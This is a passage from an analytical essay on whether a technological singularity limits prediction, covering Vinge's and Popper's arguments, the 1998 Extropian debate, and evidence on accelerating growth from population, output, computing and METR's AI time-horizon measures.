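Popper wrote that his argument rules out social prediction only to the extent that growing knowledge influences the developments being predicted. For example, a demographer can estimate the number of thirty-year-olds in twenty years by counting today's ten-year-olds, without knowing any future science.

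Even where future knowledge matters a great deal, people can often predict something about it without describing any discovery in advance. The chip industry kept to Moore's law for decades, although nobody at the start knew the manufacturing methods that later chips would need. Physicists can say that no future engine will produce energy from nothing. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, so a company with a large portfolio can plan its budget without knowing which drugs will work.

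Deutsch could reply that new knowledge can prove any of these forecasts wrong, as it did the one about europium. But a fallible forecast can still beat a baseline. Whether frequencies like the one for drugs hold up has to be checked against the record, because logic alone does not settle it.

Popper's limit also moves forward with time. In 2030 people will not know the discoveries of the 2030s, and in 2040 they will know those but not the discoveries of the 2040s. The limit has applied since the Stone Age, and it would apply even if people made only one discovery a century. If knowledge grows faster, the consequences of unknown discoveries may arrive sooner, but Popper's argument is no reason to expect a particular date after which prediction fails.

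### Mark Twain and the goldfish

In Vinge's argument, the limit on prediction does have a date, the arrival of the first superhuman mind. He ran into the problem as a young writer, when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article for Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment.

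In a 1995 interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, Vinge said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he illustrated this by saying that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, people could explain our world to him and he would understand it in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

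Popper's argument applies to Twain, who could not have predicted the inventions of the next century but would have understood them. A goldfish could do neither, so Vinge's claim is mainly about understanding and is stronger than Popper's. Vinge conceded that his claim applies only to people who stay as they are. The comparison also does not show that our position relative to superhuman minds would be like the goldfish's rather than Twain's.

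### Predicting the result but not the moves

Part of Vinge's idea can be proved in chess. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So a weaker player cannot predict all of its moves without a machine's help.

The proof rules out only the exact, unaided prediction of every move. Even a weak player can foresee an obvious recapture, and people with a similar program of their own might predict a great deal.

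Yudkowsky (2008) added in *Belief in Intelligence* that someone can predict a result without predicting any of the steps that lead to it. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, and Yudkowsky tries to guess their moves. He is too weak a player to tell the two apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. When he believes that Kasparov is the better player, he believes that the game will end in a win for Kasparov.

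His everyday example is a ride to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot guess whether the driver will turn left or right at the next junction, but confidently expects to arrive. That expectation requires that the driver wants to get there, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

Predicting the moves in a game can be much harder than predicting the winner. If you have a one in two chance of guessing each of a program's moves, your chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion. But if the program is rated 800 Elo points above you, the odds that it will beat you are about 100 to 1. So you can predict the winner before the game starts, even though you can predict the exact sequence only a few moves ahead. A stronger program's moves would be harder still to predict, though you could be more confident that it would win.

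This kind of ignorance differs from ignorance about a random process. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. You are equally unsure of either player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you assume that you missed a reason for it, whereas if RandomBlue does so, you expect to win sooner.

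Prediction is easier in chess than elsewhere because everyone knows the goal and the rules. A novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, knows that it will not knock the board over. Politics and business have no fixed list of legal moves. A superhuman mind might pursue its goal by a method nobody had thought of, with side effects that matter more to us than the goal.

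According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an observer can infer something even when the goal is also unknown. For example, someone who found a well-designed alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry energy without knowing what the energy was for. Many different goals require energy, materials and information, so we might expect a superhuman mind to acquire them. This prediction is too vague to help much with practical decisions, such as where to build a school.

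### The replies of 1998

In the 1998 exchange, Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison for assuming that minds stand on a ladder of intelligence and that none can understand another much higher up. He thought that understanding another mind depends mainly on the ability to think abstractly at all and on how much one knows about minds in general. In his view, goldfish cannot understand humans because they lack abstract thought, while humans have both abstract thought and language and can explain almost anything to one another. He added that groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any one person.

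*Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson 1998), an email from two months earlier, argued that computer science, psychology and related fields already let us imagine many kinds of mind. For superhuman minds to be incomprehensible, the world would have to start producing minds that fit none of our concepts long before it had produced all the kinds we can imagine, and those minds would have to be the ones that matter. Hanson saw little reason to believe this. He expected a fog rather than a wall, because it would be hard to work out how so many kinds of mind would interact.

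Recent evidence from chess supports him on one point, since it suggests that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman player knows. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program much stronger than any human, and looked for ones missing from human play. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. However, four players are a small sample, and practice may explain some of the improvement.

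Hanson's reply is much weaker as an argument about forecasting. He wrote that people can understand just about anything important "given enough of us and enough time", but a forecast has to be ready before the event. A person with a pencil can in principle do anything a computer does, but at one operation a second, without sleep, they would need about 32 years to follow what a processor doing a billion operations a second does in one second. Events might therefore be fully understandable and still be over long before anyone had worked them out.

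Finney (1998), writing on the Extropians list, accepted that we might be like insects to superhuman minds, but argued that insects, which probably understand nothing, can still do something comparable to prediction. A butterfly's instincts contain a simple model of the world in which large animals are possible threats, and the model works for humans too, since some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for millennia without knowing anything about human thought. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that we can describe.

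His argument shows that creatures with very unequal minds can share a predictable world. But natural selection fitted these insects' instincts to living near people over a very long time. The dodo had evolved on Mauritius without people and did not fear them, and it died out within about a century of the arrival of Dutch sailors in 1598. When the first superhuman minds appear, our position might be closer to the dodo's than to the insects'.

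Bostrom proposed predicting the later world from the goals of its superintelligences. He argued that humans will create or become these superintelligences, so they should be able to influence what the superintelligences value, and that the superintelligences will have the technology to shape the world accordingly. He therefore suggested listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each value is best satisfied by a particular state of the world, and history would follow a set course towards one of these states. He also expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to behave in ways that economics can partly predict.

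Ordinary forecasters are better equipped to predict what the builders of a superintelligence will want than to predict a superhuman mind directly, but this helps only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give it other values. He considered a superintelligence whose sole goal was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one. He also conceded that even if we knew the machine's dominant value, we might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would serve that value best, or to imagine living in the result.

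Nielsen looked for things that no mind could do, however intelligent. He thought faster-than-light signals were very likely impossible, because they would make it possible to send messages into the past. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only principles known since the 1920s, which suggests that today's physics may imply other limits that nobody has noticed. Computer scientists have also proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve the Succinct Circuit Value problem, so a superintelligence running on one couldn't either.

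These predictions are the most secure in the exchange because they don't depend on anyone's goals. But Nielsen admitted that they are arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether much could be said about future politics or economics. He did suggest that parts of human life might stay as predictable as before. Humans and bacteria both have some claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly need different things, and superhuman machines might similarly leave many human activities alone.

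### Vinge's answers

Vinge was surprised that most critics now questioned his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, most doubters had questioned whether anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, but he thought the mild version of his claim was "still very credible".

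He also described a superhuman mind that would be fairly easy to imagine. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the same might be true of a superhuman one. Its conscious self might be not much deeper than ours, but its intuition would be extraordinarily good and draw on vast amounts of information. We could then understand what it wanted and decided, though not how it knew what to do. Yudkowsky is in a similar position when he watches Kasparov play chess.

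Vinge accepted several of Nielsen's points. He had once suggested that any goal humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he agreed that Nielsen had found exceptions. He liked the idea that superhumans might live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, but worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck here with us.

Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death". Vinge (1993) had already speculated that the world after the singularity would have extremely fast communication between minds, and that pieces of a self could be copied and merged. But he kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable. In a 2008 interview that Orban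 published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that he was probably more on the side of the event horizon than most people, and he used the goldfish comparison again.

We can know some things about a world with superhuman minds, because physics rules some things out and knowing a mind's goals can let us predict results. But a weaker mind cannot predict all the decisions of a stronger one, and it may miss methods and side effects when the rules are open-ended. It remains unsettled whether people could understand such a world if someone explained it to them. The grandmasters' progress is encouraging, but chess is a small part of what a superhuman mind might think about.

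For questions that depend on individual decisions, this could produce something close to a fixed limit. Even one day before the first superhuman mind arrives, a forecaster might be unable to predict what it will do the day after its arrival. But the limit need not last, because once such minds exist, people can record how often they do various things and forecast from those frequencies. The arrival may also have no single date, since machines overtake people at different times in different fields. Chess programs overtook the best human players decades ago, which made the programs' moves hard to predict but did not make the rest of the world hard to predict.

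### What growth is still needed for

Vinge uses exponential growth to help date the arrival of superhuman minds. His essay reports that researchers in 1992 disagreed about how far computers fell short of the human brain. Some thought the largest machines were within a factor of 1,000. Others suspected that single neurons compute much more than most people believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years from 1992, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years, in 2012, and the larger in about 66, in 2058. These dates also depend on an assumption about software, because hardware equal to the brain would not guarantee an equal mind.

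Exponential growth does not explain why superhuman minds would be hard to predict. Vinge's essay describes four routes to superhuman intelligence, including biological improvement of the human brain, which he did not count among the routes that depend largely on better computer hardware. If his argument is sound, minds produced this way would be just as hard for the rest of us to predict. He also would not consider growth in computing a singularity if it did not produce superhuman minds.

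How fast the world would change after the arrival affects how much time people would have to react, but it is a separate question from whether they could have foreseen the change. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that there might be a threshold, because computers still supplied too little of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if computers came to supply most of it, the economy might double only every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

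Sandberg notes that Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model and that historical growth data probably cannot support or contradict models of a prediction horizon.

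## Testing whether growth is accelerating

Historical data can test the first premise of the singularity argument, that some quantity important to human affairs grows exponentially or faster. The simplest test is to check whether the doubling time has shortened. The result often depends on which quantity, scale, period and rival curves the analyst chose beforehand.

### Four choices

The same scientific research can appear to progress linearly or exponentially, depending on which findings are counted. According to Rescher's law, which Sandberg includes in his survey, the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of the money invested, while the number of second-rate findings may grow in proportion to it. If investment grows exponentially, first-rate findings therefore increase linearly, while the total number of findings may increase exponentially.

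The scale matters because testing for acceleration means comparing the size of gains, and many measures only rank things. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that this comparison requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. AI benchmarks are not interval scales. A rise from 0 to 5 percent on a test of making scientific breakthroughs could change the world, while a rise from 90 to 95 percent on a school exam might change very little.

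The choice of period can reverse the result. World output growth fell from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, so a chart that starts in 1960 shows a slowdown, even though one that starts in 1700 shows acceleration.

Many tests compare a faster-than-exponential curve with a single exponential but leave out the possibility that the growth rate changed once and then stayed constant. The table compares the hyperbolic quantity from earlier sections with an invented one that takes ten years to double the first time and five years each time after that.

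| Year | Hyperbolic | Exponential with one break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 19 | 20 | 7 |
| 20 | infinite | 8 |

Up to year 15, the two curves differ by at most about 6 percent, which is less than the typical error of von Foerster's population formula. With good data up to that year, an analyst could confidently reject a single exponential and still not know which of the two curves was right.

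### Population and world output

Kremer tested the longest record in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). Using published estimates of world population, he compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. The growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people, and this linear relationship accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to be proportional to population.

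However, growth rates were close to zero for almost all of the million years, so the slope comes mainly from the last three centuries. The relation also no longer holds. It implies growth of 4.3 percent a year for today's 8.2 billion people, but the actual rate is below 1 percent.

Kremer's other test compared isolated regions, so it did not depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had better technology and denser populations by 1500. The regions did rank in order of size on both measures, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. There are only five regions, and they also differed in their crops and animals, but the ranking supports his explanation of why growth sped up.

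In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model included random shocks to growth, so it produced a range of possible futures. In the best fit, each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46 percent, which corresponds to an exponent r of about 1.55 in the equation for faster-than-exponential growth. Output became infinite in nearly all the simulated futures, with a median date of 2047.

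That date looks too early even if we accept the model. With r at 1.55, output reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 only if it was growing by roughly 6.5 percent a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. Roodman acknowledged that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. He read the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast.

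Hanson read much the same history as a series of steps. He fitted two million years of estimated world output with three exponential modes, which Sandberg identifies with hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years, and a hyperbolic curve fitted worse. In his model, the growth rate stays roughly steady within each era, then becomes more than a hundred times higher in the next. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next jump would come this century. A jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days.

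The 6.3-year doubling time is a weak point in Hanson's fit, because world output has never doubled that fast. Even at the pace of the 1960s, doubling would have taken about 14 years. The fit therefore implies that the industrial mode had not fully taken over when Hanson published it in 1998 and that growth would keep rising, but it has not.

The farming era should distinguish the two readings, because hyperbolic growth speeds up throughout it and growth within a single mode does not. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied many of Kremer's figures, estimated that there were 5 million people in 5000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average doubling time was about 980 years before AD 1 and 1,130 years after it, whereas under von Foerster's formula it should have fallen from about 2,800 years to 770. These estimates favour Hanson, but others for 5000 BC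 go as high as 20 million, which would make the first doubling time 1,620 years and mean that growth accelerated somewhat during the era. Estimates of early output are no more reliable, since they mostly multiply these population figures by an assumed income per person.

### Information technology

Records of technology cover shorter periods but are much more accurate. *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), by Béla Nagy and three colleagues, tested six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which began in the nineteenth century. It rejected exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant, for all six series, but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times.

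This is the best evidence that a technology central to the singularity argument has grown faster than exponentially. It does not show which faster curve is right, because a few exponentials joined end to end would also fail a test for a single exponential. Kurzweil's figures for computing speed per dollar could fit either pattern. His trend had reached one doubling a year, but Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found in 2022 that the speed per dollar of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 had doubled about every two and a half years.

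Chislenko remarked that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, so an analyst who picks the most impressive series of the day will tend to pick one near the end of its fast growth. Sandberg describes a 1975 study by François Meyer and Jacques Vallée that found faster-than-exponential and probably hyperbolic growth in many fields, including power, manufacturing, typesetting and speed. Airliners fly no faster today than they did in 1975. Meyer and Vallée expected the trend to change, because they thought infinite growth impossible. An analyst can reduce this selection bias by choosing the series before looking at the data and keeping any that turn out to have levelled off.

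### Lists of milestones

Some authors avoid measuring any quantity and count turning points in history instead. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins proposed a formula for the dates of "mindsteps", fundamental changes in human thought:

year = −30,629 + 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + ... + 1/4ⁿ)

The mindsteps get closer together as they approach 2053. The formula has three adjustable numbers, and Sandberg notes that Hawkins based it on only five data points. The formula puts a mindstep in late 2021, and an enthusiast might count OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a successful prediction. The definition of a mindstep is so loose that some event will fit almost any date.

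People can agree on a list of milestones and still fit different curves to it. Modis concluded from his milestones that complexity follows an S-curve and that we are about halfway up it. Kurzweil plotted the same milestones and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade.

Sandberg adds that we have more records of recent events and that they seem more dramatic to us. This bias can produce apparent acceleration by itself. Suppose one important event happens every year throughout history, and historians remember an event from *a* years ago with probability 3/*a*. They will list about seven events from 10 to 100 years ago, seven from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and seven from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. The gaps between remembered events shrink towards the present, as they do on Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, even though the events happen at a constant rate.

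### Nordhaus's economic signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether fast progress in computing can speed up the whole economy, and looked for signs of this in ordinary economic statistics. Suppose computing grows by 20 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent. If computing makes up 5 percent of the economy, total growth is 2.9 percent, and if it makes up half, total growth is 11 percent. So for growth to accelerate, computing's share has to rise. It will rise if people and firms readily replace other things with computing as it gets cheaper. Otherwise, they spend a shrinking share of their money on computing, and the slow sectors hold growth back.

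Nordhaus derived seven tests from this model and applied them mainly to US data. They include whether spending is shifting towards information goods, productivity growth is accelerating, wages are rising faster, and capital is taking a growing share of national income. Only two tests came out positive. Capital's share of income had risen, and so had the share of information technology within capital. At past rates, both would take about a century to reach the levels that indicate a singularity in his model. He had reached the same conclusion in a 2015 working paper.

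These tests avoid several of the problems above, because Nordhaus derived the signs from a model and governments had defined most of the statistics for other purposes. But his data end before the release of ChatGPT, and if firms began quickly replacing workers with AI, the national accounts would show it only after a delay. The tests are therefore better at showing that no economic acceleration has happened yet than at ruling one out in the next few years.

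### Measures of AI progress

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of human working time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes on half of its attempts. (It is a measure of ability and has no connection with the prediction horizon.)

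METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it revised its tasks and estimates, and the blog post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. This means the doubling time had fallen from about seven and a half months to under four. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR replaced in November.

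So the doubling time has roughly halved. *METR Time Horizons* attributes this to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from their successes. The post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that stage took up a sizable share of computing budgets. If this is right, the fast growth is temporary, and extending it as a hyperbola would be a mistake.

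The growth trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. This is because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

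The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can also add more difficulty for AI in some ranges than in others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy range in about 2023 and 2024, so it does not explain the faster growth since then.

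The tests also have few tasks left that are hard for the newest models. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous record, from a model released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. Even if the five-hour figure were exact, the doubling time between the two models could have been anything from three weeks to two and a half years.

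*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The evidence for acceleration is therefore strongest for tasks whose results a computer can check.

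Conventional benchmarks can make progress seem to slow because their scores have a ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 86.4 percent with GPT-4 in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2 percent in 2025. Time horizons were growing faster than before while these gains shrank. MMLU scores levelled off because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which prevent even a model that knows every right answer from scoring much above 93 percent.

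### Training loss and algorithms

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

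This is a striking change, but it rests on less than a year of data. The new rate also cannot last, because it would bring GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to zero in under six years, and no model can predict text perfectly.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of the figures he gave for OpenAI's models, with their scores on an index of general capability:

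| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but a lower index than o1 or o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. A chart of loss alone would have left out much of the progress of those years. Kaplan also warned that companies can shift the figure by changing their training data or the format of the test, and that only the slopes are comparable between companies.

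Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated growth of about sixfold a year. The difference is weak evidence of acceleration because the two studies used different methods.

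The result also depends on the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10 percent in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If researchers compare algorithms only on the largest runs, they credit the algorithm with gains that also required more computing power. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because AI companies probably repeat the comparison every few months.

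Algorithms seem to account for much of the recent progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. The article also describes an unreleased model from November with a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than any released Claude model.

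The runaway argument depends on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, as Newsroom America reports. But METR described significant uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A single doubling could also be a one-off gain from better tools. To show a feedback loop, researchers would have to measure the speed-up repeatedly and find that it grows as the models improve.

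### What a finite stretch of data can show

Ord pointed out in August 2026 that even perfect measurements would not settle whether growth reaches infinity. The answer depends on the returns to improvement at every level of capability, however high, and data cover only the levels that AI has already reached.

The hyperbolic quantity that becomes infinite in year 20 reaches 1,000 about a week before the end of that year. A second quantity could follow exactly the same curve up to 1,000 and then continue as an ordinary exponential that doubles every five days. Nobody could distinguish the two during the thousandfold rise, yet the second never becomes infinite.

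A rising growth rate also doesn't show that a capability will become infinite at a finite date. In Ord's example, a capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months. This is faster than exponential growth, but the capability is still finite at every date.

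An analyst can get a definite answer only by assuming the form of the equation. If growth follows kA^r at every level, for example, a finite stretch of data is enough to estimate r, which determines whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Kremer and Roodman both assumed such power laws, so the infinities in their models come partly from the choice of equation. Ord still counts increasing returns over some range as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that AI companies also report their generation times, since these determine whether an asymptote is possible.

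He also warns against treating METR's time horizons as a measure of intelligence. A time horizon, like the average time between a system's mistakes, can become infinite while the model still lacks creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. METR's tasks do not test either of these abilities.

### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that evidence of this kind cannot support the growth that singularity writers expect. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

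- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in constant prices produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it is, the work gets only ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit growth, as they have begun to limit the shrinking of transistors.
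- Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

Thorstad then examines two defences of the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in the machines people design, and gave the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing compared with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that high returns will last. The second defence, Bostrom's model of hyperbolic growth, assumed that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with constant research effort, but keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971.

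The objection to Chalmers is convincing, and Ord's result makes it more general. The argument from linear gains is weaker. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published a year later, is a candidate. The time horizon does not settle the dispute, because the choice between hours of work and Elo points is partly a choice of scale, as the earlier chess example showed.

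Falling research productivity does not by itself prevent acceleration either. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, an 18-fold rise in research effort means that each doubling took about 14 percent more work than the one before. Suppose machines take over all the research and work twice as fast after every doubling. Each doubling then takes 57 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into 4.7 years, compared with four years in Solomonoff's simple model. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion with a full growth model that included declining research productivity. The think tank FAI disputes this conclusion in *the limits to explosive growth*, arguing that their model needs several very large assumptions and that research productivity is falling sharply.

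Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a tenth of the work in this example cannot be sped up, a doubling never takes less than about ten weeks, and growth eventually becomes exponential. That would still be ten times the historical pace, so his argument is stronger against unlimited acceleration than against a dangerous burst of it.

Critics have also questioned how extraordinary the claim is. If world output has grown hyperbolically for thousands of years, as Roodman's fit suggests, a further acceleration would continue an old pattern. But the same record includes half a century of slower growth, and it measures economic output, not intelligence. Thorstad is still right that the published evidence does not justify confidence in sustained growth over many orders of magnitude, but these replies show that a shorter period of acceleration is more plausible than his five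 reasons suggest.

### Growth data and the prediction horizon

None of these tests measures how well people can predict events. Sandberg doubted that growth data could settle whether there is a prediction horizon or an intelligence explosion, because such tests work only if the singularity results from a large process already under way.

His survey includes a simple case in which that assumption fails. Suppose machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. People hardly notice differences among machines much less capable than themselves, so nothing seems to happen until machines reach the narrow range of human ability, and then they seem to leap ahead. A test would detect no acceleration, even if Vinge is right that nobody can predict what such machines will do.

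Conversely, a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while forecasters predict its level and effects quite well. To show that acceleration shortens the prediction horizon, researchers would have to compare growth with a record of scored forecasts. Sandberg found few models of future predictability, which did not surprise him because experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting "even without singularities".

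## Testing whether forecasts are getting worse

A direct test checks whether later forecasts have less skill than earlier ones made the same number of years ahead. If the prediction horizon stays a constant number of years ahead, skill should stay the same from decade to decade. If the horizon is shrinking, skill at each lead time should fall. If prediction fails beyond a fixed date, skill should hold steady until the forecasts reach past that date and then vanish. The invented scores below are for five-year forecasts.

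| Forecast made in | Year forecast | Moving horizon | Shrinking horizon | Wall at 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2040 | 2045 | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| 2044 | 2049 | 30% | 11% | 30% |
| 2046 | 2051 | 30% | 10% | 0 |

A fixed limit caused by hyperbolic growth would give more warning. In the earlier example, forecasters could see a little less than halfway to the critical date, so their five-year forecasts would start failing about ten years before it. Existing records can therefore show that the forecasting horizon is shrinking, but they cannot rule out a limit that still lies ahead.

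### Forecasting the cost of technology

The most thorough study of how forecast error varies with lead time is about costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to milk, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They tested a simple rule that extends the average change over the previous five years. They used hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

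In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by a constant amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Let τ be the lead time in years and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The expected squared error, in units of the squared size of a typical shock, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from the accumulated shocks and τ²/m from the error in the estimated trend. The factor in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the size of the shocks. With m = 5, a typical error at 20 years is about nine times as large as at one year. The real errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that a good year tends to follow a good year.

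Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved when they used more years of history, up to the 16 they tested. This is roughly what should happen if the trend and the size of the shocks stay constant. If these had been changing quickly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. The result is indirect evidence against a shrinking forecast horizon for these technologies, but the study pooled forecasts from all dates and did not compare one decade with another.

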